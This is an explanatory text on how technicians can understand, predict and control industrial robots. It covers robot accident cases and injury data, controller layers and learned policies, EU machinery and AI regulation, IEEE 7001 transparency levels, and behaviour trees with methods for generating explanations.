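# How technicians can understand, predict and control what a robot does

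## Why technicians need to understand what a robot is doing

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm, that moves parts or tools with little human help. An operator runs it from day to day, while a technician installs, adjusts, maintains and repairs it. Fences and sensors keep people away from the moving arm for most of a shift, but a technician's work often begins when something has gone wrong, and much of it takes place inside the fence. To work safely, the technician has to know what the robot is doing, what it will do next and why it failed.

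On 29 March 2018 an employee entered a robotic cell, the robots' enclosed work area, to troubleshoot and adjust a sensor. The employee then told the operator to restart the equipment, wanting to watch the robots move and confirm that the adjustment had worked. Three robots completed two cycles without incident, but during the third the employee entered one robot's pod. The arm moved down, struck the employee's head and pushed it onto a jig, a device that holds a workpiece in position, where a probe pierced the skull. The employee died. *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in The Machine Record's public register of robot incidents, traces this account to accident record 104653.015 of the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

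Two good cycles are fair evidence that a sensor works, but much poorer evidence of where an arm will be when a person steps under it. The account leaves open why the employee went in and whether the arm was moving at that moment. If it was still, it could have finished its program, or it could have been waiting for one of the other two robots or for a signal from the sensor that the employee had just adjusted. A person standing at the jig cannot tell these cases apart, because the information that distinguishes them is in the controller, the software that turns sensor readings and goals into movement commands.

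Sometimes the repair itself starts the robot. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the manual for its inspectors, describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signaled the robot to resume, and it continued along its path and struck the worker. In Alabama in 2016, a 20-year-old worker entered a robotic station to clear a sensor fault after an assembly line stopped. The robot "restarted abruptly" and crushed her, according to an OSHA statement in Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* (2016).

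The people outside the fence can be just as badly informed. The Korean reporter 설 (2026) describes such a case in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*. On 21 September 2026, a crew at a food plant stopped a robot that stacks goods on pallets, dealt with a fault and told everyone to leave the work area. They restarted the robot without noticing that a contractor was still inside, tidying products on a pallet. He died four days later.

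Lockout/tagout, the practice of cutting a machine's energy supply and fixing a lock and a warning tag to the switch, would probably have prevented several of these deaths. In the Alabama case, OSHA faulted the plant for having no procedures to stop machinery from starting up during maintenance. But a technician cannot watch a fault occur in a robot that has no power, and the employee in 2018 wanted to see the sensor at work. OSHA accepts that some repairs need the power on. It asks for manual mode in those cases, and warns that some of the safeguards that protect people in automatic mode may then be inactive. Knowing what the robot will do cannot replace lockout/tagout, but it matters most during work that needs the power on.

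### How many injuries happen during this work

The best American figures cover only deaths. *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths that involved a robot, found by searching the written descriptions in the federal census of fatal work injuries. In 24 of them (58.5%), the description mentioned maintenance of the robot. Seventeen of those descriptions specified the kind of maintenance, and in 12 of the 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

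The share rose from 8 of 19 deaths through 2004 to 16 of 22 afterwards. Part of that rise may be due to more detailed records, since from 2011 the census gave much more room for descriptions, and later descriptions also include the type of robot far more often.

The most useful count of injuries of all kinds comes from Korea. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) sorts 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019 by the work being done. Maintenance accounted for 43% and installation or preparation for 11%. The remaining 46% happened during operation, but the paper describes these as abnormal jobs: pulling debris out of a robot that nobody had properly stopped, checking on products, or taking emergency measures when the robot suddenly moved. Much of the work counted as operation was therefore troubleshooting. Older studies from Sweden and Japan,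 which OSHA cites, also found many accidents in programming, set-up, testing and repair.

Other American sources add cases but do not settle the share. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 accidents in reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022, and asked for more structured and detailed reports. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 claims, and the yearly number fell by 51% over the period. The study does not divide the claims by task, and a fifth of them are for strains and similar injuries, for example from lifting robot parts. It also lacked a reliable count of employees, so it could not calculate rates. The counts of deaths and of Korean accidents have the same gap, so they do not show how dangerous an hour of troubleshooting is compared with an hour of production.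 If people spend far fewer hours inside the cell than outside it, as seems likely, the risk per hour inside is higher than the shares suggest.

Individual accident records show that workers were injured during ordinary tasks. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Injured When Pinned By Gantry Robot* describes a worker who was adjusting guide rails inside a cell in 2017 when the robot cycled and pinned the worker against a conveyor. A headline in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* reports a leg broken during a sensor adjustment in 2020. In 2019, a worker troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed the interlocked door, and the arm caused severe internal injuries, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*. An interlock of this kind usually lets a machine run only while the door is shut, but its signal is the same whether or not someone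 is inside.

Guo, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Errors in Human-Robot Interaction Accidents*, examined 262 case reports to find the errors behind such accidents. Misjudging the robot's operational status was among the human errors they most often found together with robot errors, and it occurred alongside nine different ones. They list ignorance of the program or of the expected motions as a separate human error. These co-occurrences do not prove what caused what. A worker who mistakes a waiting robot for a stopped one has made an error, but the designers of the cell may have given that worker no way to tell the difference.

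### The layers of a robot

An invented example shows where information is missing. A robot arm takes metal brackets from a tray and puts them in a fixture, which holds each bracket in place for the next machine. Its action sequence, the ordered steps of the task, is locate, grasp, lift, carry and place. A camera above the tray finds the bracket, and two fingers driven by compressed air close on it. After working well for months, the arm has begun to drop brackets.

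Between the camera image and the moving fingers lie several layers of equipment and software, and each can hide a fault of its own.

| Layer | Its job in the bracket arm | A fault that can hide there |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Camera, joint sensors and a grip switch measure where things are | A dirty lens shifts the measured position by a few millimetres; a stuck switch signals a grip that never happened |
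| Task program | Sets the order of the steps and the conditions for moving on | A branch that runs once a month contains a wrong position |
| Motion planning | Turns "go to the fixture" into a path, with a speed and joint angles for every instant | The path is free of collisions but accelerates too hard for the grip |
| Motor control | Compares each joint's actual angle with the planned one, many times a second, and corrects the motor | A worn gear adds play that the corrections conceal |
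| Safety controller | Checks speed, position and gates separately from the task, and stops the arm when one breaks a limit | Someone has changed a limit, and nobody notices until the day the limit matters |

The fault is often not in the layer that shows the symptom. If the camera lens is dirty, the planner computes a perfect path to the wrong place and the motors follow it exactly. Motor control can also hide a fault, because its purpose is to cancel disturbances. As a joint wears, the motor works harder and the arm keeps reaching its target until the motor can no longer compensate. OSHA notes that operating programs do not account for accumulated mechanical wear. It also advises employers to compare checksums, short codes computed from the safety settings, because a changed code shows that somebody has altered a setting.

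People tend to expect too much of the safety controller. It has no information about whether the task is going well, so the bracket arm can drop every part in the tray without breaking a safety limit. The cell also includes equipment outside the layers, and a failing clamp or conveyor next to the arm can cause an unexpected movement even when the robot is working as its builders intended.

### Programmed points and learned policies

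Most factory robots replay what a person has taught them. A programmer moves the arm with a teach pendant, a portable control unit, and stores positions that the robot then moves to in order during production. A technician who opens this program can find the step after "lift", read its coordinates and say where the arm will go. OSHA considers this movement predictable as long as the workpiece and the surroundings stay the same. Yet even a robot of this older kind can surprise someone who has watched it for a week. OSHA also notes that programs are typically complex, that some movements happen too rarely for people to expect them, and that one program can call another that runs at a different speed or in a different position.

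A policy is a controller, learned from data, that maps observations to actions without hand-written steps. One current form is the vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. If the bracket arm ran on such a model, its instruction might be "put the brackets in the fixture", and the network would repeatedly compute the next small movements from the latest images. The network's millions or billions of numerical weights contain no line that means "close the gripper". A technician could inspect every weight and still be unable to tell what the arm would do when a bracket lies upside down.

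In return, a learned policy can adapt to changes in its surroundings. If the tray has shifted by a few centimetres, an arm that replays points will miss the bracket, while a good policy will follow the tray and may pick up a bracket it has fumbled. But this flexibility makes faults harder to diagnose. If its fingers are weak, the replaying arm drops brackets at the same step each time. The learned one might try again, grip somewhere else or pause over the tray, and the technician has to work out whether the fault is in the air supply or the neural network. The policy replaces the task program and much of the motion planning, but the sensors and motors still wear out as before. Many systems mix the two approaches, for instance by using a learned model to choose where to grip and a conventional planner to move the arm there.

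### Reliability, predictability, explainability and controllability

People often praise a robot as "trustworthy" when they mean one of four separate properties.

Reliability is the probability that the robot does its task correctly for a stated time or number of cycles under stated conditions. This probability falls as the number of cycles increases. If each cycle independently succeeds with probability 0.999, the chance of 1,000 cycles without a failure is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%.

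Predictability is how well a person who knows the robot's goal can foresee its next movement, so it depends on the person as well as the machine. CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* describes a death in July 1984 involving a robot that unloaded a die-casting machine in a fixed cycle of 27 steps, which took about a minute. The operator, who had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks before, crossed the safety rail to clear scrap from the floor, and the back end of the robot crushed him. Posch (2026) writes in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* that he had apparently thought that side was safe.

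Explainability is the ability of a robot, or of the tools around it, to give true and usable reasons for what the robot did. A message such as "Joint 4 exceeded torque limit" may be true but useless to the technician repairing the robot. A clearly worded but false reason is worse, because it leads the technician to the wrong part.

A robot is controllable, in the everyday sense, if a person can stop, correct or redirect it in time. In Japan in 1981, a robot arm crushed the maintenance worker Kenji Urada. Opening the safety fence would have cut the power. According to Posch, Urada's colleagues did not know the controls and could not help him until someone managed to shut the robot down. Holding the controls does not guarantee safety either. OSHA's *Accident Report Detail* for a 1994 death describes a worker who was holding them while he bent over a wheel to check the settings, and who apparently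 started the robot himself.

Engineers use the same word in two other ways. In control theory, a system is controllable if some input can drive it from any starting state to any chosen state in a finite time. For a linear system dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where x holds n state variables and u the inputs, this is true exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. This test doesn't consider whether a person can control the system, so the arm that killed Urada might have passed it. In ISO 26262, the safety standard for the electronics of road vehicles, controllability means the ability of the driver or other people involved to react in time to avoid harm when something malfunctions. Engineers grade it from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. This definition is much closer to what a technician needs, but it covers only avoiding harm, not getting a robot back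 to its task.

A robot can have one of these properties and lack another. OSHA describes an application that "functioned as integrated" but still struck a worker because the motion was unexpected during a programming sequence. One possible cause it lists is that the worker did not know the program. The robot did what its builders had set it up to do, but the worker could not predict it. Similarly, a learned policy could place 9,999 out of 10,000 brackets and leave technicians with no usable explanation for the one it drops. Many people would accept that, and may care more about reliability than explanations, until they have to repair the robot themselves.

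The bracket arm has the opposite trouble. Suppose that it replays programmed points. Anyone can read its five steps and foretell each movement, and it still drops parts, because the program contains the commands to close and lift and nothing about whether the bracket will stay put. That depends on friction. Two fingers that each press with force F, on a surface with friction coefficient μ, can hold a bracket of mass m during a lift with upward acceleration a only if

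2μF ≥ m(g + a),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Let the invented bracket weigh 0.5 kilograms, the fingers press with 25 newtons each, μ be 0.2 and a be 5 metres per second squared. The grip can then carry 10 newtons and the lift demands 7.4, so the bracket stays in the fingers.

If nobody has changed the speed of the lift, three things can use up that margin. The grip force may have fallen below 18.5 newtons, for example because an air line is leaking. The bracket may now weigh more than 0.68 kilograms, perhaps because a supplier has switched to thicker steel. Or a film of oil may have made the surface slippery, taking μ below 0.15. In all three cases the program runs without an error and the technician finds a bracket on the floor, but the first calls for a new air line, the second for a firmer grip setting, and the third for a clean batch of brackets.

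## Deciding what the robot must show and explain

If the builders of the bracket cell don't fit a pressure sensor, no software can later determine how hard the fingers were pressing when a bracket fell. Before anyone orders the equipment, the plant therefore has to list the information the robot must provide. Some of these requirements come from the law, and the rest come from the people who will run and repair the robot.

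### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It binds manufacturers, including a plant that builds a machine for its own use. Its Annex III contains the health and safety requirements, most of which apply only if the machine presents the hazard they address.

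The annex defines an "operator" as anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine. This includes both operators and technicians as this text uses the words, so a duty to inform operators also applies to technicians.

Section 1.1.6(g) comes closest to a right to an explanation. It applies to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such a machine to communicate its planned actions, for example "what it is going to do and why", to operators in a way they can understand. The clause does not cover an arm that replays programmed points, but it probably covers one that keeps learning in the factory. It is less clear whether it covers a policy that stopped learning before delivery, because neither the regulation nor the annex defines "self-evolving".

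The clause also covers only planned actions, not past ones. It belongs to a section on ergonomics, which aims to reduce fatigue and stress. A robot that announced every movement correctly could comply even if it gave no reason for dropping a bracket a minute earlier.

Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, applies to ordinary machines too. The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and be able to provide that information at all times in an easily accessible form. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, and of any change to the software or its configuration, whether legitimate or not. The main purpose is to reveal tampering, but the evidence is just as useful in a repair. If the arm began to drop brackets on Tuesday and somebody changed its configuration on Monday night, the technician can check that change first. The section does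 not specify how long this evidence must be kept or who may read it.

Section 1.2.1, on control systems, requires two kinds of record. Every machine needs a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after the machine enters the market or service, and the log must cover the five years after each upload. On machines with self-evolving behaviour, software-based safety systems must also record data on their safety-related decisions, and this data must remain available for one year. If a camera that detects people stops the arm, the record should hold the data behind the stop, but it need not cover the policy's choice of a bad grip.

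Both records exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The clause gives technicians no access to them, even though technicians are operators under the same annex. A plant that wants its own staff to read such data should ask for a separate maintenance log in the purchase contract.

Section 1.2.1 also requires that people be able to correct a self-evolving machine "at all times" to maintain its inherent safety, but it does not specify who makes the correction or how quickly it must take effect. The control system must also prevent changes to settings that could create a hazard, which limits what a technician can adjust. Among the events that need particular attention, the section lists the fall of a piece held by the machine, which is the bracket arm's symptom. If a falling bracket could hurt someone, the drop is a safety law issue as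 well as a production loss.

Section 3.2.4 requires more for remote supervision, but it applies only to autonomous mobile machinery. It would cover a self-driving cart that brings trays to the cell, but not an arm bolted to the floor. The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, along with alerts about dangerous or unforeseen situations that require intervention. The supervisor may only start or stop the machine remotely, or move it to a safe position and state. They may do so only while they can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a device, and the protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to run unless the supervisory function is active.

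Some of the regulation's most helpful clauses for technicians do not concern autonomy. Automated machinery must have a connector for diagnostic equipment, and users must be able to test the safety functions where applicable. The instructions must include the diagrams and explanations needed for repair, and the method to follow after a breakdown. However, the connector's usefulness depends on the data it provides, and the regulation does not list which signals should be available to technicians.

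### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added its own requirements. A briefing from EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, gives the example of a vision system that detects people near a machine (*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). Its manufacturer might have needed one conformity assessment for the AI component and another for the complete machine.

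The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed that prospect. It was adopted on 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to AI in machines.

In exchange, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers given to it by Parliament and the Council. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's provisions on matters such as record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and logs. Until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can follow those written for the AI Act.

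Readers who look up the Machinery Regulation may find the consolidated text of 29 May 2026, which predates the Omnibus and so lacks the Commission's new duty in Article 8. The only amendment it includes is a 2024 regulation that added definitions for market emergencies. The Omnibus did not itself change the Annex III clauses described above.

Industry groups had argued that the two laws duplicated each other. In its press release *AI omnibus* (2026), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the end of double assessment and estimated that this would save a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in the first year. Machine-tool makers made a similar complaint about cybersecurity in CECIMO's *Simplification Priorities for the Digital Omnibus* (2025), warning that firms would have to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules first and then redo the work for the EU's Cyber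 Resilience Act. They asked for a delay, ideally until December 2027, but the Omnibus did not change the date of those rules.

Trade unions objected to the loss of directly applicable safeguards. industriAll Europe, which represents workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, asked whether there was any evidence of a disproportionate burden on manufacturers. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), two leaders of the European Trade Union Confederation, argued that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication, and that standards cannot create a protection missing from the law. They imagined a forklift whose AI fails to brake for the driver's colleague, where the driver has no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

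The text of the Omnibus partly supports the unions on duplication. In one recital, EU legislators describe the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them" and point to articles that let firms combine the assessments. In another, they write that applying both laws to machinery "might lead to overlaps". The unions' complaint about a two-year gap is weaker, because the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products to 2 August 2028. Their better argument concerns the content of the delegated acts. The real effect depends on that content, as EUROGIP notes, and a plant that orders a robot in 2027 may have to do so without knowing it.

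The new requirements may also not cover much of what goes wrong in a cell, because they will apply to high-risk AI that is a safety component or is itself a machine. The amended definition describes a safety component as one that serves to prevent or reduce risks, or whose failure endangers people or property. That includes a camera that stops the arm when someone approaches, but probably not a model that only chooses where to grip a bracket, unless a dropped bracket could injure someone.

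### Transparency levels in IEEE 7001

The IEEE, an engineering association, takes a different approach in IEEE 7001-2021, its standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) described the draft standard in *IEEE P7001* and argued for treating transparency as a measurable, testable property. A plant can use the standard to assess a robot it owns or to specify one it plans to buy.

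According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, each of five groups has its own five levels, from minimally acceptable to stringent. A robot therefore has no single score and can rank high for its users but low for accident investigators. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Group | What the group needs | Example in the bracket cell |
|---|---|---|
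| Users | A simple way to understand what the system is doing and why | A display at the gate reads "waiting for fixture" |
| Certification bodies | Enough detail to scrutinise the system's processes | A description of how the safety controller decides to stop the arm |
| Accident investigators | A way to trace the internal processes that may have led to a malfunction or accident | A time-stamped record of the cycles before the event |
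| Expert advisers in legal and administrative cases | Enough transparency to inform their advice | The same record, with proof that nobody has altered it |
| The general public and bystanders | Information about AI systems and how they function | A sign that tells visitors what the cameras watch |

The five groups do not include technicians. While the arm is running, a technician at the gate needs what a user needs. After the arm drops a bracket, the same technician has to do an investigator's task, tracing an internal process back to a fault, but during a shift and without an investigator's authority to demand records. A purchase contract should therefore set a level on both the user and investigator scales and entitle the technician to the information under each. It should also spell out what each chosen level means, because "level 3" is defined differently for each of the five groups.

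### What people ask robots

In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people what they would want to know from a robot, whereas standards start from what experts think people need. Each participant watched four or five short videos of household robots and read two scenarios, then wrote questions for the robot and rated how important each one was from 1 to 5. The researchers sorted the 1,893 questions into 12 categories and 70 subcategories.

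The most common questions were about the details of carrying out the task (21.4%), followed by the robot's capabilities (12.6%) and how well it had performed (10.7%). Questions about how the robot would handle a difficult situation and how it makes sure its actions are correct were less common, but people rated them the most important. Why-questions, the main focus of research on explainable robots, had the second-lowest average importance.

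That last result is a poor guide to what matters in a repair shop. The participants watched household demonstrations, few of the scenarios included a failure, and nobody had to fix anything. They also rated only the questions they had written themselves. A technician with a stopped line and brackets on the floor will probably care a great deal about "why" questions.

Other findings carry over better. People who described themselves as novices asked more about simple facts, such as what the robot had done, while experienced users asked more about difficult situations and how the robot makes decisions. An operator in the first week and a technician with ten years' experience may therefore need different screens. The paper also warns that a language model without access to the robot's logs may make up an answer. The plant therefore needs a source of data for each question on its list, and a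 chat window alone does not provide one.

### A requirement list for the bracket cell

The requirement "The robot shall be explainable" is useless because nobody can test it. A testable version specifies the question, who asks it, when they need the answer, and what the cell must provide. For example, a technician can use a stopwatch to check the requirement "Within one second of a pause, the display outside the gate shows which signal the arm is waiting for."

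To find out why the robot dropped the bracket, the technician needs the grip force and the bracket's mass from the same cycle, along with the acceleration of the lift. Separate alarms for a grip force below 18.5 newtons and a bracket above 0.68 kilograms can miss a drop caused by the two in combination. Suppose the force has fallen to 20 newtons and the bracket weighs 0.6 kilograms. The grip can now carry 2 × 0.2 × 20 = 8 newtons, but the lift requires 0.6 × (9.8 + 5) = 8.9 newtons, so the bracket falls without setting off either alarm. If the readings together leave enough margin, the most likely cause is a slippery surface.

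Showing too much information is also a fault. The European Union requires that the information for controlling a machine not overload the operator, so the gate display should show only what people need to know before they enter or restart the cell. A technician can call up the rest.

The following list assumes the arm may run on either programmed points or a learned policy. The time limits in the list are invented, and a real plant would set them after its own risk assessment. The recorder's design and the stop functions in ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, need separate requirements.

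| Question | Who asks, and when | What the cell must provide | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the arm stopped, or is it waiting? | Anyone at the gate, before entry | Its state and the signal it is waiting for, within one second | Plant's own rule, after the accidents with waiting robots |
| What could make it move again? | Technician, before touching a sensor | A list of every signal that would let the program resume | Annex III, 1.2.1: no unexpected start |
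| Is anyone still inside? | Operator, before a restart | A full view of the cell from the controls, or a system that blocks the start; if neither is possible, a warning with time to leave | Annex III, 1.2.2 |
| What will it do next, and why? | Technician, during powered work | The next step, its target and the reason for it, before the arm moves | Annex III, 1.1.6(g), if the arm is self-evolving; otherwise the contract |
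| Which software is running, and what has changed? | Technician, at the start of a repair | Versions of the task program or policy and of the safety software, with the date and author of each change | Annex III, 1.1.9, in part; the contract for the rest |
| What happened when the bracket fell? | Technician, within five minutes of the drop | Step, grip force, bracket weight and lift acceleration from the same cycle, with camera images | Contract, since 1.2.1 gives technicians no access |
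| What would it do with an upside-down bracket? | Technician, before production resumes after a change | A trial in simulation or at reduced speed, with the result on file | Contract, prompted by the questions that users rated most important |
| How can I correct it? | Technician, at any time | A way to change the grip or restore the previous version, with a block on settings outside the safety limits | Annex III, 1.2.1, in part; the contract for the rest |

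## Building action sequences that people can read and predict

A technician working in the bracket cell with the power on needs to know what the arm will do next, and why, before it moves. Whether the cell can show this depends largely on how its builders wrote the task program. They can choose from five main forms of program.

| Form of program | How it works | What a technician can see | How it copes with the unexpected |
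|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Runs a list of commands from top to bottom | Every movement, in order | Badly: after a failed grasp, the arm carries nothing to the fixture |
| State machine | Keeps the robot in one state, such as "grasping", until an event triggers a transition to another | The present state and every state that can follow it | Well, if the programmer has drawn a transition for each event |
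| Behaviour tree | Re-evaluates a tree of checks and actions many times a second | The running action, its place in the task and the checks that led to it | Well, because any check can interrupt the running action |
| Automated planner | Computes an order of actions from a goal and from each action's conditions and effects | The plan, before it runs | Well, but the plan can differ from one cycle to the next |
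| Single learned policy | Maps camera images straight to movements | The images and the movements, with no named steps between them | Often best, though nobody can read off what it will do |

State machines and behaviour trees are the closest alternatives. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024) used both to control a robot that fetches and delivers a cube. The robot behaved the same way under each, so the choice mainly affects the people who read and maintain the program. The simplest state machine had five nodes and four transitions, but after a disturbance it could only restart from the beginning. A version that could resume at any step needed six nodes and 18 transitions.

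Trees are not always smaller than state machines. By the formulas in the same paper, a tree with five actions has about 34 boxes and lines, while a state machine that can recover has 29. If the programmer adds two more actions that can interrupt all the others, such as an emergency retreat, the tree has 48 and the state machine 51. Trees do not clearly need fewer edits either. Adding a step that tucks in the arm took six elementary changes in the tree and five in the state machine, while adding a slower alternative movement took two in the tree and four in the state machine. The tree's main advantage is that changes stay in one branch. A programmer can swap the priority of two interrupting actions by moving one branch past the other, whereas the same change in the state machine affects the code of every state.

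Someone who watches the robot rather than programming it may still prefer the state machine. Iovino and colleagues acknowledge that a state machine's transitions determine what can happen next, whereas a behaviour tree can jump to any other part of the tree at any moment, so operators need more training to follow a tree. Some software helps by colouring the running node yellow, successful nodes green and failed ones red.

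The file format also affects how easily technicians can inspect and keep track of an action sequence. *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026) calls BehaviorTree.CPP the de facto standard library for behaviour trees in robotics. The library reads trees from XML, a structured text format that a technician can open, compare with an earlier version and keep on file. By contrast, most current state-machine tools for robots define states and transitions directly in program code.

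A planner can also write a behaviour tree automatically. It works backwards from the goal, adding an action to achieve each unmet condition. Iovino and colleagues show how this can go wrong if two conditions are in the wrong order. Their robot drives to the delivery point empty-handed, then sets off to fetch the cube. As soon as it moves, the condition "at delivery point" becomes false, so it turns back, and it repeats this indefinitely. A technician could check every node in that tree individually and find nothing wrong, because the fault is in their order.

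### How a behaviour tree runs

The root of the tree receives a signal, called a tick, at regular intervals, for instance ten times a second. The tick travels down the tree, and every node it reaches returns Success, Failure or Running.

The nodes at the ends of the branches are actions and conditions. An action moves the robot or runs some other code, and returns Running until it has finished. A condition checks a fact, such as the state of a switch, and normally returns Success or Failure immediately.

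The nodes above them control where the tick goes. A sequence ticks its children in order until one returns Failure or Running, then passes that value up. It returns Success only if all its children succeed. A fallback also ticks its children in order, but it stops at the first one that returns Success or Running, and it returns Failure only if they all fail.

An ordinary sequence starts again from its first child at every tick. A sequence with memory resumes at the child that was still running, which suits steps that should not repeat at every tick. A decorator has one child and changes its result. A retry node, for example, runs its child again after a failure.

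Han, Giger and colleagues (2021), in *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees*, modelled a robot that picks up screws, retries when it fails and finally asks a person for help. The bracket arm can use the same arrangement:

```
Fallback: deliver bracket
├─ Condition: bracket in fixture and released?
└─ Sequence: move bracket to fixture
   ├─ Fallback: get bracket
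   │  ├─ Condition: bracket held clear of tray?
   │  ├─ Retry: three attempts, then Failure until reset
   │  │  └─ Sequence with memory: pick up bracket
   │  │     ├─ Action: locate
   │  │     ├─ Action: grasp
   │  │     └─ Action: lift
   │  └─ Action: raise arm, call operator and wait
   ├─ Fallback: reach fixture
   │  ├─ Condition: arm at fixture?
   │  └─ Action: carry
   └─ Action: place
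```

The grasp succeeds if the grip switch closes and fails if the switch is still open after a second. Suppose that on the first attempt the fingers close on the edge of a bracket and slip off.

| What happens | Values that the nodes return |
|---|---|
| The camera searches the tray | "In fixture?" Failure, "held clear of tray?" Failure, locate Running |
| The camera finds a bracket and the fingers begin to close | Locate Success, grasp Running |
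| The fingers slip off and the switch stays open | Grasp Failure, so "pick up bracket" Failure; the retry node counts one failed attempt |
| The camera searches again | Locate Running |
| The fingers close on the bracket and the arm rises | Locate Success, grasp Success, lift Running |
| The bracket clears the tray and the arm sets off | "Held clear of tray?" Success, "at fixture?" Failure, carry Running |
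| The arm lowers the bracket into the fixture | "At fixture?" Success, place Running |
| The fingers let go | "In fixture?" Success, so the whole tree returns Success |

The root returns Running in every row except the last, where it returns Success, so someone who looks only at each cycle's result will never learn that a grasp failed. If the air line is slowly leaking, retries can hide the problem for weeks, so the retry count is worth recording and displaying.

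Suppose the bracket falls while the arm is carrying it. At the next tick, the condition "held clear of tray?" fails, the carry stops, and the arm turns back to the tray for another bracket. Under a fixed script, the arm would have continued to the fixture without a bracket. The tree's response is better for production, but it could surprise a technician who has seen the arm complete the same carry many times.

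The call for help needs even more care. After three failed grasps the arm rises and waits, and a technician may come in and press the grip switch to test it. The condition "held clear of tray?" then succeeds, and a tenth of a second later the arm starts moving toward the fixture. In OSHA's account, cleaning a light-beam sensor restarted a robot in the same way. To prevent this, the builders can put the whole tree under a new sequence. The sequence's first child is a condition that, after a call for help, fails until someone presses a reset button outside the gate. This makes it safer to work near the robot, but it does not replace lockout/tagout or the safety controller.

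### Reading reasons off the tree

Since every node has a name and a parent, software can use a tree to answer questions. Han and colleagues' algorithm answers "What are you doing?" with the name of the running node. It answers "Why are you doing this?" with the nearest ancestor that has a different name, skipping decorators. During a grasp, the bracket arm would reply, "I grasp in order to pick up bracket." The root's name gives the overall goal, and the named steps below a goal explain how the robot achieves it. Another algorithm looks for failed nodes to report what went wrong.

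Han and colleagues tested the algorithms on a robot that inserts a gear into a machine and on a simulated taxi. These case studies show that the method works on different trees, but not that the answers help anyone, and the paper says a user study is still needed. The quality of an answer also depends on the names programmers choose. For example, one answer from the taxi reads "I drop off passenger in order to go drop off passenger."

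A technician can read an action's purpose from a well-named behaviour tree, but more often wants to know its cause, such as why the arm went back to locating the bracket instead of lifting it. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) presents a method for answering questions of the form "Why A and not B?"

While the tree runs, their software records each node's return value and every change in the robot's variables, such as the state of the grip switch. It also builds a causal model of what depends on what. Part of this model comes from the tree. In a sequence, for example, a child runs only if the one before it succeeded. Engineers have to supply the rest by listing which variables each action or condition reads and changes, and how those variables affect one another.

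To answer why the robot did A instead of B, the software restores the recorded values for that moment, changes one of them and recalculates the result. If the result is now B, the original value counts as a reason. If no single change is enough, the software tries two at once, then more, up to a limit. For the bracket arm, the software might answer, "The arm did not lift because the grip switch was open. If the switch had been closed, the arm would have lifted the bracket."

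The technician can then ask why the switch was open. Low air pressure can appear as a reason if the engineers included air pressure in the causal model, but the search will never find oil on the brackets if they left that out.

Love and colleagues tested the method by changing one starting variable at a time and checking whether the explanations included it. They made 1,800 comparisons on small random trees, and the change affected the robot's behaviour in 687. The explanations included the changed variable every time and took at most 0.4 seconds to produce. In a larger simulation, a tree of 33 nodes and 26 variables controlled a robot that led a person through a memory exercise. The behaviour changed in 196 of 200 runs. The explanations again included the changed variable every time, and took half a second on average to produce.

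These perfect scores show that the search works, but they are weak evidence about a real cell, because in both tests the simulated world followed the same rules as the causal model. The tests also involved no people. The method assumes that the same conditions always produce the same result, while a real grasp with the same readings may hold once and slip the next time. It does not yet cover decorators, so the bracket tree's retry node would have to be replaced, perhaps by a fallback with several copies of the "pick up" branch. The software can also give too many explanations. In the memory exercise it gave about ten per question on average, and as many as 37.

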